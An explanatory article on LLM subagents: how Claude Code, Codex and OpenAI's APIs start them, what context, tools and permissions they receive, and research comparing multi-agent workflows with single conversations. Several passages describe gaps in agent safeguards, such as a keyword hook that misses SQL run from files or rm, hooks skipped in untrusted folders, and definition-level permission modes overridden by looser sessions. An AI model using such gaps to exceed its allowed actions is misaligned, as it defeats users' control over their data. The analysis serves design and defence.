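# LLM subagents, context windows, names and personas

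## What a subagent is, and why some call it only a new context window

A subagent is a language model that another agent starts to do part of a larger task. It usually begins with an empty conversation and a prompt the other agent has just written, does its part, and reports the result back. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code start subagents to search a code base, run a test suite or review a change. Research assistants start several at once, each on a different part of a question. Many subagents have a name and a job title, such as "code reviewer". Some engineers see a subagent as a specialised worker with its own tools, while others see it as the same model called again with different text in its context window.

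### Model calls, context windows and agents

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. It keeps nothing between calls. A chat program seems to remember earlier messages only because it resends the whole conversation with each new one. *You Should Write An Agent* (Ptacek, 2025), a post on the blog of the hosting company Fly.io, builds a working chat program this way in about fifteen lines of Python. The program adds each message and answer to a list of strings and sends the whole list to the model on every call. Ptacek calls the model "a stateless black box" and the conversation an illusion that users create for themselves.

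A model's context window is the text it can read in one call, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information about the task. In *Subagents*, a chapter of a guide to working with coding agents, Willison puts the usual upper limit at around a million tokens and adds that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000.

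Ptacek also tried the program with two lists. One began by telling the model that it was Alph and only told the truth, and the other that it was Ralph and only told lies. The program added every user message to both lists, sent one list at random to the model, and added the answer to both, so the two context windows differed only in their opening line. When the user asked for 2+2, the model answered 4. The user then asked if it was sure, and it answered, "Absolutely—it's 5." This was one playful run, not an experiment, but it shows that changing the opening line can be enough to get two characters out of one model.

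A chat program becomes an agent when it gains tools and a loop. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as reading a file or running a command. The model only writes the request, in a fixed format. An ordinary program called the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. The harness also builds the context and enforces permissions. Ptacek's example had a single tool, which pings a network host. When asked about the connection to Google, the model requested pings of three Google addresses, although nobody had written a loop over addresses.

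### A code review, taken apart

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a login page. The agent writes the code and hands the review to a subagent. The agent that hands out the work and receives the results is called the main agent or, in some papers, the orchestrator. *Create custom subagents*, a chapter of Anthropic's Claude Code manual, includes a complete definition of a suitable reviewer that fits in one short text file.

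The settings at the top of the file give the subagent's name, `code-reviewer`, and a description that helps the main agent decide when to delegate to it. They also give it tools to read files (Read), search them (Grep and Glob) and run shell commands (Bash), and the same model as the main agent. The prose below the settings begins with "You are a senior code reviewer" and then gives instructions to list the recent changes, focus on the modified files, work through a checklist and sort the findings into critical issues, warnings and suggestions. The checklist includes readable code, no duplication and no exposed passwords or keys.

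That prose is the subagent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places before the conversation. It is also a role prompt, because it describes the subagent's job and how to do it. Only the opening sentence is a persona, the part of a role prompt that identifies who the agent is. The checklist would work just as well without a persona. People tend to confuse the persona with the whole role prompt, which causes trouble in experiments because a test that deletes "the role" may delete both the persona and the working instructions. The agent name is `code-reviewer`, the label that the harness, the programmer or another agent uses to select this type of subagent.

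The file doesn't mention the login page. That information comes in the delegation message, the task description that the main agent writes when it starts the subagent. In a real example that Willison reproduces, the user had asked Claude Code, in a single sentence, to highlight the individual characters that had changed in a page's comparison view. Claude Code started a search subagent with a prompt that listed four kinds of code to find, three directories to check and several keywords to try. An ordinary subagent receives the delegation message, its system prompt and some project information that the harness adds, but not the earlier conversation. A fork instead starts with a copy of the main agent's whole conversation.

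### Four parts

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, describe any agent, main agent or subagent, by four parts:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

| Part | What it holds | In the code review |
| :- | :- | :- |
| I, instruction | the objective and what counts as success | the role prompt and the delegation message |
| C, context | the background that the agent works from | project notes and anything else passed along |
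| T, tools | the actions open to the agent | Read, Grep, Glob, Bash |
| M, model | the language model that does the work | the same model as the main agent |

Ruan and colleagues group I and C as working memory, and T and M as capabilities. Their main agent fits the same scheme and has only two tools. Delegate takes a complete (I, C, T, M) and starts a matching subagent, and Finish returns the final answer.

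Agent names and permissions have no slots of their own. A name may appear as text in I. The closest fit for permissions is T, if a tool that needs the user's approval counts as a different tool from one that runs freely.

The notation helps locate the disagreement. I and C reach the model only as text in its context window. The tools partly do too, because the harness sends a description of each one with the call. But telling a model that it may edit files doesn't give it a function for editing them, and text in the window can't turn a small model into a large one.

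### Two views of the same machinery

Ptacek says subagents are trivial to implement: "just a new context array, another call to the model." He is right about the code. In the fifteen-line program, a subagent would be a second list and one more call to an existing function. In the notation, it would be a new I and a new C.

Ptacek's remark means that subagents are easy to build, not that a subagent would give the same answer as the main conversation. Alph and Ralph are a small counterexample to the second claim. Right after the remark, Ptacek recommends giving each call different tools, and the same post notes that separate contexts with separate tools change the security problem. Ptacek also describes agents as arrays of strings with a block of configuration attached, and T and M are part of that configuration.

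Willison describes a subagent as a fresh copy of the coding agent with a new context window. Willison grants that specialist reviewers, test runners and debuggers can be useful, but warns against splitting work across dozens of them, because the main value of subagents is that they save the main agent's context. If it has tokens to spare, the main agent is "perfectly capable of debugging or reviewing its own output". This is an experienced user's judgement, unsupported by measurements. A reviewer that has never seen the author's reasoning might do better or worse than one that has, and we would need to compare them to find out.

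Anthropic has put the other view most plainly, calling subagents "pre-configured AI personalities" in 2025, each with a purpose and an area of expertise. Its definition no longer mentions personalities and now describes specialised assistants, each with its own context window, system prompt, tool access and permissions. Tool access and permissions are the strongest support for this view. The reviewer in Anthropic's example has no Edit or Write tool, and no text in its context window can give it one. It does have Bash, and a shell command can overwrite a file, so Anthropic's label "read-only" is accurate only as far as the role prompt and the session's permission rules prevent such commands. The settings can also assign the subagent a cheaper model, and then Ptacek's phrase no longer quite fits, because the second call goes to a different model.

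Some designs give subagents their own storage as well as tools. On Cloudflare's developer platform, a program requests a subagent by name, and each subagent has its own isolated database. That database belongs to the subagent even when no model call is running, whereas a subagent that is only a list of strings is gone once the harness discards the list.

Ruan and colleagues treat the two views as descriptions of two existing kinds of system, and they criticize both. Subagents that are only isolated threads keep clutter out of the main conversation but have no special capability for subtasks that need one. Subagents with fixed roles have special capabilities, but people have to write the roles by hand, and no list written in advance covers every subtask. In their own system, the main agent fills in all four parts for each new subagent. They place Claude Code among the fixed-role systems, but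 that description no longer fits well, because Anthropic also ships a general-purpose subagent and the main agent can choose a subagent's model when it starts one.

### From job titles to saved context

The role-playing systems of 2023 copied human job titles. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired two chat models to work on an idea such as a trading bot. A system message told one model that it was a Python Programmer and the other that it was a Stock Trader, and the trader then gave the programmer instructions one at a time. The prompt template included the line "Never flip roles!" because in early trials the models had swapped roles, repeated instructions and fallen into endless loops, so the role text served partly to keep the two sides of the conversation apart. *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023) used a whole virtual company, called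 ChatDev, with a chief executive, a chief product officer, a chief technology officer, programmers, reviewers, testers and art designers. These agents talked two at a time through design, coding, testing and documentation, and an average program took just under seven minutes and cost about 30 cents. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) copied a firm's procedures as well as its titles. Each of its five roles had a name, a profile, a goal and constraints, and some had tools, such as web search for the product manager and code execution for the engineer. The agents passed each other structured documents, which avoided idle chat between roles. All three systems set their roles before the work began, and none had a main agent that started helpers as needed.

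In June 2025 Willison inspected the traffic between the coding agent Claude Code and its model and found a tool called `dispatch_agent`, whose description contained no job title. The tool started a new agent that had five tools for finding and reading files, could not change them, and replied with a single message. The description recommended using it for searches that might need several attempts. That same month Anthropic published an account of its research system, which Willison quotes at length. It described search as compression, in which subagents read widely in their own context windows and pass only the most important tokens to the lead agent. Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. It also reported that multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, against four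 times for agents in general, so the gain may come as much from using more tokens as from separate windows. In October Willison asked Claude Code to document a project's templates with subagents, and five of them, working in parallel, used about 420,000 tokens in total in roughly two minutes. Anthropic's current manual still includes job titles for custom subagents, but the first reason it gives for using a subagent is to keep a side task from flooding the main conversation with search results and logs. Its list of five benefits puts preserving context first and specialised behaviour fourth.

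### Three separate questions

It is hard to say whether a subagent is "only a new context window" because the phrase covers three questions that need different evidence.

If the same model receives exactly the same text and settings, its output doesn't depend on whether the harness calls it a subagent, and two answers can differ only because of randomness in sampling. In practice the text is rarely the same, because the subagent lacks the earlier conversation and has a role prompt that the main agent lacks. An experiment has to vary these one at a time to find out which of them affects the output.

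We can tell whether two agents have different powers from the settings and the harness, specifically from T, M and the permissions. A reviewer that cannot edit files has different powers from a main agent that can, even if both would write the same review word for word.

Whether a subagent is a different agent depends on what you count. Ptacek's program has one agent if you count models and two if you count contexts or names. The choice matters, for instance, when someone has to decide whether a review by the same model under another name is an independent check.

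## How a subagent is started and what it is given

In Claude Code, the main agent starts a subagent the same way it reads a file, by requesting a tool, which the harness then runs. The tool is named Agent. The request contains the subagent's type, a short task description to show the user, and the delegation message. It can also set the model and its effort level. The harness gets everything else the subagent starts with from files and settings, which it reads after the main agent has written the request.

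### One delegation, from request to report

At the start of a session, the harness puts a description of every available subagent into the main agent's context, but none of the role prompts. Anthropic doesn't load a role prompt until its subagent runs, because even the descriptions take up room. Claude Code warns the user when the descriptions of added subagents pass 15,000 tokens in total. So when the login page is ready for review, the main agent picks `code-reviewer` from its name and a sentence or two of description, normally without having read the checklist that the reviewer will work through.

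The programmer can make the choice instead by typing @ and selecting the reviewer. The programmer's message still goes to the main agent, which writes the delegation message from it.

The harness then checks whether it may launch the reviewer at all. It refuses if the user's settings block that type of subagent or if 20 subagents are already running. It usually refuses, too, if the definition lists tools and none of them exists. Otherwise it builds a new context from these pieces:

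- The reviewer's own system prompt, plus a few details such as the working directory. The reviewer does not get the system prompt that the main agent runs under.
- The delegation message.
- The project's instruction files, `CLAUDE.md` and its relatives, in which a team writes down its conventions and commands.
- A snapshot from the version-control program Git, with the current branch, the changed files and recent commits. The harness takes it when the subagent starts.
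- The full text of any skills that the definition names. A skill is a reusable set of instructions kept in a file.

The subagent doesn't receive the main agent's conversation with the user, the files the main agent has read, or the skills the main agent has used. It also doesn't receive the notes that Claude Code keeps for the main agent between sessions or the writing style the user has chosen for answers. If the programmer ruled out a password library an hour ago, the reviewer won't have that information unless the main agent included it in the delegation message or someone wrote it in a project file.

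The reviewer can find out a lot on its own. The first step in its checklist is to run `git diff`, which prints recent changes, so it reads the login code from the disk rather than relying on the main agent's summary. It can't learn the reasons behind the code this way unless a file records them.

Claude Code's built-in subagents for searching and planning, Explore and Plan, start without the instruction files or the Git snapshot, which makes them faster and cheaper. Anthropic argues that most rules needn't reach these subagents because the main agent still has the instruction files when it reads their results. If a subagent does need a rule, such as not to search the project's `vendor/` directory, Anthropic advises the user to repeat it when asking for the search.

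The reviewer runs in the background by default, while the programmer and the main agent keep working. If it requests a tool that needs approval, the request appears in the main session under the subagent's name, and the programmer can refuse it without stopping the review.

When the reviewer finishes, the main agent receives a single report. The reviewer's tool calls, the files it read and its reasoning stay in a separate transcript, which Claude Code keeps for 30 days unless the user changes the setting. The harness scans the report before the main agent reads it, because the reviewer may have read a file or web page containing planted instructions. The scan adds a backslash to text that imitates Claude Code's own messages or the start of a user's turn, and puts a warning line above a report that mentions the settings for switching off permission checks, but it deletes nothing. The report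 also arrives under a header stating that any instructions or approvals inside it are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user.

### How OpenAI does it

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has subagents. Willison's *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* calls them "very similar to the Claude Code implementation". A Codex subagent's definition also consists of a name, a description, a role prompt and optional settings. Codex comes with a general-purpose agent, a worker for carrying out changes and an explorer for reading code.

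The two products differ more in who makes the decisions. Claude Code's main agent delegates on its own when a task fits a subagent's description. According to OpenAI, the local versions of Codex delegate when the user asks for it or when a project's instruction file or a skill calls for it. If the subagent's definition file names one model and the main agent requests another, Claude Code uses the model the main agent requested, while Codex uses the one in the file.

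OpenAI also sells subagents to programmers who build their own applications, and one of those designs is much simpler. In its Responses API, OpenAI gives every agent the same model and tools. The harness adds a standing text to each agent's context that describes all of them as "equally intelligent and capable". When an agent starts a subagent, it can use the `fork_turns` parameter to set how much of its own context to pass along. In the four-part description, T and M are therefore constant, and the main agent can vary only I and C. This design fits Ptacek's account of a subagent as a new list of text and another model call almost exactly. The harness mostly delivers messages between agents and limits how many run at once, by default to three besides the main agent.

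Subagents in a second OpenAI product, the Agents API, have slightly different tools. They inherit the main agent's connections to outside services, including the credentials, but they can't use function tools, which developers define in the application's own code.

### Five ways to start

The same text can reach a model in several ways. The table compares five of them in Claude Code, using the code reviewer as the example.

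| How the work starts | Text at the start | Tools and model | Who gets the answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A person pastes the delegation message into a new session | default system prompt, project information, the pasted message | the session's own | the person |
| The main agent starts a fresh subagent | the reviewer's system prompt, project information, the delegation message | from the definition, minus a few tools that no subagent gets | the main agent |
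| The main agent starts a fork | the main agent's system prompt and whole conversation, plus the task | same as the main agent | the main agent |
| The main agent resumes a finished subagent | that subagent's own earlier conversation, plus a new message | the tools of its first run; normally the same model | the main agent |
| A person runs `claude --agent code-reviewer` | the reviewer's system prompt, project information, whatever the person types | from the definition | the person |

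Pasting the delegation message by hand does not reproduce the subagent. In a new Claude Code session, the message comes under the default system prompt, which doesn't include the checklist. If the person pastes both the checklist and the message into an ordinary chat window, the model has no tool for running `git diff` and no code to review. The closest a person can get by hand is to start a new session on the reviewer's definition and enter the delegation message as the first message, as in the last row.

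A fork starts with the main agent's whole conversation, but its tool calls are not added to that conversation. It is also cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs all that background. The provider stores results for text the model has already processed (the KV cache) and can reuse them as long as the beginning of the context stays identical. A fork's context begins with the same text as the main agent's, so its first request reuses those results. Anthropic recommends forks when any other subagent would need too much explaining, or for trying several approaches from the same point. A fork cannot start another fork.

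Each new request to the Agent tool creates a new instance, which shares only its definition with earlier instances of the same subagent. The main agent can also resume a finished instance by sending it a message, because the instance's transcript is kept. The instance then continues with its full history, including the tool results and its reasoning. For example, a reviewer that has just read the login code could go on to the password reset without rereading the shared files. If the programmer stopped a subagent by hand, the harness rejects the main agent's message and reports that the user cancelled the subagent. The programmer can restart it by typing into its transcript.

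Not every harness allows this. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that doesn't save its subagents' messages, so each delegation starts without the messages from earlier ones.

### One definition, two positions

The command in the last row of the table, `claude --agent code-reviewer`, runs the main agent itself on the reviewer's definition. The reviewer's prompt replaces Claude Code's default system prompt, and its tool list and model apply to the whole session. The same file produces a subagent when another agent requests it. "Subagent" therefore describes an agent's relation to its caller, and nobody can tell from the definition alone whether an agent will be one.

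Bui arrived at the same arrangement while building OpenDev, which first had separate classes of agent for planning, exploring code and generating web pages. These became awkward when one subagent had to combine jobs, such as a web generator that also plans, so Bui replaced them all with a single class. The main agent and every subagent are now instances of that class, with different prompts and tool lists. The program treats any agent with a restricted tool list as a subagent, which works only because OpenDev's main agent always has the full set.

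What an agent can do depends partly on whether it runs as the main agent or as a subagent. When the reviewer runs as a subagent, Claude Code removes the tools for asking the user a question and for ending the conversation, even if the reviewer's definition lists them. The definition can also restrict which types of subagent the reviewer may start, but Claude Code applies that restriction only when the reviewer runs as the main agent.

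### Tools and permissions

A subagent's definition can list the tools it may use, the tools it may not use, or both. With neither list, the subagent inherits the main conversation's tools, except those that Claude Code withholds from subagents. These lists usually restrict the subagent, but a definition can also give it tools that the main agent lacks. In Anthropic's example, the definition of a browser tester connects it to a program for operating a web browser. The main agent doesn't get the browser tools, and their descriptions stay out of its context.

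OpenDev restricts its planning subagent by including only tools for reading in its schema, the list of tool descriptions that the harness sends with each call. Bui prefers this to checking each tool request as it comes in, because the model never receives a description of a tool it can't use. An earlier version had no planning subagent and instead switched the main agent into a read-only planning state. The agent sometimes failed to leave that state, and a person had to step in.

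Early versions of OpenDev also gave subagents all the main agent's tools. Bui reports that this cluttered the context, confused roles, and caused conflicts when the main agent and a subagent updated the same to-do list at once. Bui writes that restricting each subagent to the tools for its own job "improved both focus and efficiency". This is a developer's recollection, without counts or a controlled comparison, and Bui doesn't describe what the role confusion looked like. The to-do conflicts had an obvious cause in the shared list, and OpenDev fixed them by letting only the main agent edit it. It is less clear whether identical tools confuse roles in general. OpenAI's Responses API deliberately gives every agent identical tools, which suggests the problem isn't severe with current models.

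A subagent's permissions are separate from its tools, so it may have a tool for editing files and still need the user's approval for every edit. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can set a permission mode, which determines what needs approval, but the main session's mode can override it. If the user has told the main session to accept all edits or skip permission prompts, the subagent does the same, even if its definition sets a stricter mode. Similarly, in Codex, permission choices that the user makes during a session apply to new subagents even if their files specify something else. A strict permission setting in a definition can therefore stop applying in the very sessions that have the fewest other checks. A tool list is more reliable because it still applies in those sessions.

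No agent can grant permission on the user's behalf. A subagent in Claude Code treats messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary task instructions, but those messages don't count as answers to a pending request for approval. If the user answers a background subagent's request with "allow this for the rest of the session", the permission also covers the main agent.

### The database reader

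A tool list can only grant or withhold a whole tool. An agent that queries a database from the command line needs Bash, which can also change the data. Anthropic's documentation gives an example of how to handle this, a subagent named `db-reader` that combines a request in the prompt with a check in the harness.

The subagent's role prompt opens with "You are a database analyst with read-only access" and later tells it to refuse requests to insert, update or delete data. Its only listed tool is Bash, and nothing so far enforces the read-only access.

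The restriction comes from a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, here before every Bash command. The harness passes the command to the script, which searches it for nine words used to change a database, including INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP. If the script finds one, it exits with code 2. The harness then blocks the command and sends the subagent the script's error message saying that only SELECT queries, which read data, are allowed.

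Suppose someone asks `db-reader` to correct a customer's email address. If the model follows its prompt, it declines. If it writes an UPDATE command anyway, perhaps because the delegation message was strongly worded, the script stops the command before it reaches the database. Anthropic describes the hook as a backstop for this second case.

The script is still a simple word search, so it blocks some harmless commands and allows some dangerous ones. It blocks a query for log entries whose action was "delete", because the command contains that word. It allows a command that runs database instructions from a file, because the dangerous words are in the file. It also allows `rm`, which deletes files, because it looks only for database words. A database account without write permission would protect the data more reliably, however the command was worded.

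The hook can also fail to run. On macOS and Linux, it fails and blocks nothing if the script isn't marked as executable. If the definition belongs to a project folder that the user hasn't yet marked as trusted, Anthropic's harness starts the subagent anyway, skips its hooks and records an error in a debug log. In both cases, the only protection for the data is again `db-reader`'s prompt, which still opens with the sentence about read-only access.

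The code reviewer has the same gap without the backstop, and Anthropic's current description of it no longer uses the label "read-only".

OpenDev's five layers of protection are prompts, tool schemas, the approval system, checks inside the tools, and hooks. Bui wanted each layer to work even if the others fail. This is a sensible aim because a prompt or a single script can easily fall short, but Bui reports no test of how much each layer catches.

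### Nesting, files and memory

A subagent can start subagents of its own. Anthropic suggests this for a reviewer that sends each finding to a separate verifier, which keeps the checking out of the main conversation. To prevent runaway delegation, Claude Code limits subagents to three layers below the main conversation by default. The user can change this limit; in July it was fixed at five. At the limit, the harness withholds the Agent tool, so the subagent has to do the work itself. A fork at the limit keeps the tool in its list but gets an error if it uses it. This is presumably to preserve the KV cache, since a different tool list would change the beginning of the context. OpenAI's Responses API sets no limit on depth.

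A subagent has its own context window, but by default it works in the main agent's directory, so two subagents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. In OpenAI's Agents API, all agents in a session also share one file system, and OpenAI says that agents editing the same files must coordinate. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can instead specify a worktree, which is a second working copy of the same Git repository. The harness then keeps the subagent's commands inside the worktree. It blocks any command that would point Git back at the main copy, as well as any command whose text doesn't make clear where Git would run.

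As Anthropic described the setting in July, the separate worktree starts by default from the project's default branch, not from the state the main agent is working on, so a reviewer there would not find the new login page. Isolation is therefore better suited to trying out a risky change than to inspecting unfinished work.

A definition can also give a subagent a folder for notes that last from one run to the next. Claude Code stores this folder under the agent's name. Depending on the setting, the folder covers all of a user's projects or a single project, where the team can share it. Each time the subagent starts, the harness adds the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever is less, to its system prompt, along with instructions for keeping the notes up to date. For example, a reviewer subagent could record in March that the project keeps its passwords in an unusual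 place, and a new instance could use that note in June.

Memory differs from resuming, which continues one instance with everything it has read. Memory passes on only what an earlier instance chose to write down, but it reaches every later instance. The model reads the notes as ordinary text, which a person could paste into any window, but a pasted prompt doesn't come with a folder that the subagent keeps updated. Turning memory on also gives the subagent the Read, Write and Edit tools so that it can manage its notes, so a reviewer subagent whose tool list leaves out Write and Edit gets them anyway.

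### The choice of model

By default, a Claude Code subagent runs on the same model as the agent that started it. If a reviewer runs on Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap model, its own subagents also run on Haiku, even if the main conversation runs on the larger Opus. The model also determines how much a subagent can read, because the subagent has the same context window as its model.

Ruan and colleagues measured how much the choice of subagent model matters by running AOrchestra's subagents on different models. They used GAIA, whose 165 questions for general assistants require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The main agent always ran on Google's Gemini-3-Flash and could delegate up to ten times, with up to 50 steps for each subagent. For comparison, they also ran each model as a single agent that could not delegate.

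| Model | Score as a single agent | Cost per task | Score as subagent | Cost per task |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 49.09% | $0.07 | 80.00% | $0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.93% | $0.19 | 71.52% | $0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.70% | $0.03 | 67.87% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.55% | $0.05 | 67.27% | $0.28 |

Switching the subagents from Gemini-3-Flash to DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, lowered the score by 12 points and the cost by more than four fifths. Over the whole set, Gemini-3-Flash answered about 20 more questions correctly and cost about $107 more, or a little over $5 per extra correct answer. Whether that is worth paying depends on the cost of a mistake, which may be far more than $5 in a security review and nothing for a missed file in a routine search.

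A more expensive model wasn't always a better subagent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost more than Gemini-3-Flash and scored lower, although it had done slightly better as a single agent. With 165 questions, chance alone moves each score by three or four points, so the single-agent ranking is unreliable, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini are effectively tied as subagents. Only Gemini-3-Flash's lead over those two is clearly too large to be chance. Gemini-3-Flash may have had an advantage because the main agent also ran on it, but Ruan and colleagues didn't test that. All these models are now at least a generation old.

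In the reverse setup, with a weak main agent and strong subagents, the score also fell. It dropped from 80.00% to 56.97% when Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was the main agent and Gemini-3-Flash still did the subtasks. Training Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 recorded runs of a stronger main agent raised the score to 68.48%. The drop is bigger than the one from cheaper subagents, but Qwen3-8B is also a much weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.2, so we can't tell from the two drops which position matters more. The results do show that a capable subagent can't fully make up for poor delegation.

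In another run, the main agent could choose a model for each subtask, as Claude Code's main agent can. This setup scored 72.12% and cost $0.70 per task. Ruan and colleagues then had another model rewrite the main agent's instructions over five rounds, using the scores and costs of earlier runs. This raised the score to 75.15% and lowered the cost to $0.57 per task. Giving every subtask to Gemini-3-Flash still scored higher, but cost 22 cents more per task.

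## When several agents and one conversation produce the same output

Ruan and colleagues changed the model within a fixed system. Many multi-agent systems instead run every agent on the same model and vary only the prompts, the tools and the order of the calls. Xu and colleagues (2026) call this a homogeneous workflow in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*. They prove that, under certain conditions, one agent in a single conversation produces the same output as the whole workflow, and they test a cheaper version of the idea on standard benchmarks. The proof is sound, but it applies to fewer systems than it seems to and doesn't cover the version they tested.

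### The proof

Xu and colleagues describe each agent as a triple (b, p, τ), where b is the base model, p the system prompt and τ the set of tools. In the four-part description, b corresponds to M, p to part of I, and τ to T. The triple omits context because all the agents read one shared history.

Each step t of the workflow goes like this:

1. The routing rules read the history so far, h(t−1), and pick the next agent.
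2. The model receives that agent's system prompt and the history, and writes a message.
3. If the message requests a tool, the harness runs it.
4. The harness adds the message and any tool result to the history, which becomes h(t).

The single-agent version keeps one conversation and swaps in the right system prompt before each call. Proposition 1 says that the two versions then have the same distribution over transcripts. For every possible transcript H,

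P(single agent produces H) = P(workflow produces H)

The proposition has three conditions. Tools must have the same effects whenever they get the same inputs. The routing rules may depend only on the history and the tool outputs. The model must either select tokens by a fixed rule, such as always taking the most likely one, or use the same random numbers in both versions.

The proof is by induction on the steps. Both versions start from the same task, so h(0) is the same. Suppose that both have the same distribution over histories up to step t−1. For any one of those histories, the routing rules pick the same agent in both versions, because they depend only on the history. The model gets the same system prompt and history, so it writes any given message with the same probability. The tool gets the same request and returns the same result. The two versions therefore also have the same distribution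 over histories up to step t.

The third condition is stronger than necessary. If both versions sample independently, two runs may produce different text, but each possible transcript is still equally likely in both versions. Fixed decoding or shared random numbers are needed only to get the same transcript every time.

### A writer and a reviewer

Suppose a workflow has two agents, a writer and a reviewer, and the task is a function that accepts passwords of 12 or more characters. Given the writer's prompt and the task, the model writes `len(p) > 12` in 30% of runs, which wrongly rejects a password of exactly 12 characters. Given the reviewer's prompt, the task and that code, its output points out the mistake 80% of the time. The mistake is therefore both made and caught in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of runs. This figure is the same whether the harness keeps two agents in memory or keeps one list of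 messages and replaces its first entry.

Renaming the reviewer doesn't change the output if only the harness uses the name. If the harness prints speakers' names in the history, or the system prompt mentions the name, the name is part of the model's input, and the multi-agent and single-conversation versions must use the same name to match.

The proof narrows down where a difference could come from, because a model call has no inputs other than its text and settings. If a separate reviewer does better than a continuation of the original conversation, the reviewer read different text, had different tools, ran on a different model or was called at a different point.

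### Who reads the whole history

The notation gives every agent the full history h(t−1), which is a more restrictive assumption than any of the three conditions. A fresh subagent in Claude Code starts without that history.

Suppose the user had said earlier that passwords must be longer than 12 characters, and the main agent left this out of the delegation message. A reviewer with the full history would accept `len(p) > 12`, but a fresh one might report it as a bug. Both run on the same model with the same role prompt, but the proposition doesn't apply because they read different text. A programmer could reproduce the fresh reviewer by sending the exact text it read in another call, but that call would have a second context window.

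The proposition fits group chats much better. *MarkovSim* (2026) includes a survey of agent systems for computer simulation, and in several of them a manager broadcasts every message to every agent. The agents in such a system divide the labour but all work from the same growing conversation.

According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026), a single agent can faithfully replace a multi-agent system if and only if three conditions hold: the agents' messages can be put in sequence without losing information, their outputs depend only on a shared history and not on any private state, and they all use the same model. Li counts pipelines, writer-critic loops, and routers with workers as replaceable, but not debates, independent parallel samples, or agents with private information. Claude Code's subagents look like Li's routers and workers,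 but each keeps a private transcript, so they fail the second condition.

Debate may not belong on Li's list. Xu and colleagues' proof applies if two debaters take turns and each reads everything the other has written, because telling a debater to oppose the other only adds text to its system prompt. The proof doesn't apply if they write their opening answers without seeing each other's.

### What the KV cache saves

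Xu and colleagues also argue that one conversation is cheaper, because the model can reuse its KV cache from one step to the next. They compare the costs with two sums over the steps:

C(multi) ∝ Σ (L + g)

C(single) ∝ Σ (ΔL + g)

Suppose three calls have contexts of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. Separate agents that share no cache process every context in full, for a total of 4,500 tokens. A single conversation processes only the tokens added since the previous call, so its total is 1,000 + 500 + 500 = 2,000. These totals exclude the work of generating the answers. If the context keeps growing by 500 tokens per call, the totals after 20 calls are 115,000 for the separate agents and 10,500 for the single conversation. The gap widens because the separate agents' total grows with the square of the number of calls.

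As with forks, the saving lasts only while the beginning of the context stays the same. The stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, and the system prompt comes first. If the harness replaces the writer's system prompt with the reviewer's before the third call, the model has to process all 2,000 tokens again. *SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reprocessing for any change to the earlier part of a context, including when a subagent starts with its own system prompt. The single agent in the proof swaps system prompts whenever the role changes, so it would lose most of the saving.

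For this reason, Xu and colleagues build their single agent differently, adding each role prompt to the end of the conversation as a user message. In the proof, the input to the second call of the password example is the reviewer's prompt, the task and the code, in that order. In the implementation, it is the task, the writer's prompt, the code and then the reviewer's prompt, so the reviewer can also see the writer's instructions. Because the inputs differ, equal output is no longer guaranteed. The saving comes from the implementation, and only experiments can show whether it works as well as the design in the proof.

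The formula also overstates the saving compared with a well-built multi-agent system, because it assumes that separate agents never share a cache. In *Context as a Resource*, Tian, Hu and Du (2026) run several tasks in separate contexts that all begin with identical text, including the description of every tool, even those a particular context is not allowed to use. The harness blocks forbidden tools when the model requests them, because removing their descriptions would invalidate the cache. The workers had a cache hit rate of 97.9%. Reading cached text still takes time, and in Pan and colleagues' model of serving time, each generated token takes longer as the stored context grows.

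### Running the same workflow both ways

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used workflows designed by AFlow, a search program that writes workflows as Python code and keeps improving the ones that score well. They also wrote their own search program, OneFlow, which starts from a single plain call to the model and runs for 20 rounds. In each round, one model proposes a bolder workflow and a second model revises it to make it cheaper. The aim is to maximise α × performance − β × cost, where α and β set how much each matters.

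Claude Sonnet 4 designed AFlow's workflows, and GPT-4o mini played every role in the main tests. The researchers ran each finished workflow both as separate calls and as one conversation. The table shows scores, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
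| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that one conversation matches or slightly exceeds the multi-agent version. Their results support this for OneFlow, but for AFlow, one conversation scored lower on four of the six benchmarks and 1.2 points lower on average. The 3.7-point drop on HotpotQA is far larger than the variation of about 0.2 points between runs.

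One possible cause is that AFlow's workflows can ask for several independent answers and then choose among them. In a single conversation, the model writes its second answer with the first in its context, so the answers are not independent. Li lists independent sampling among the things a single agent can't reproduce. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

OneFlow's two versions tied on HotpotQA, with the same score, cost and token counts (1,559 in and 190 out). We would expect this if the workflow made only one call per question, leaving no separate calls to merge, so the tie probably isn't evidence that one conversation can match several agents.

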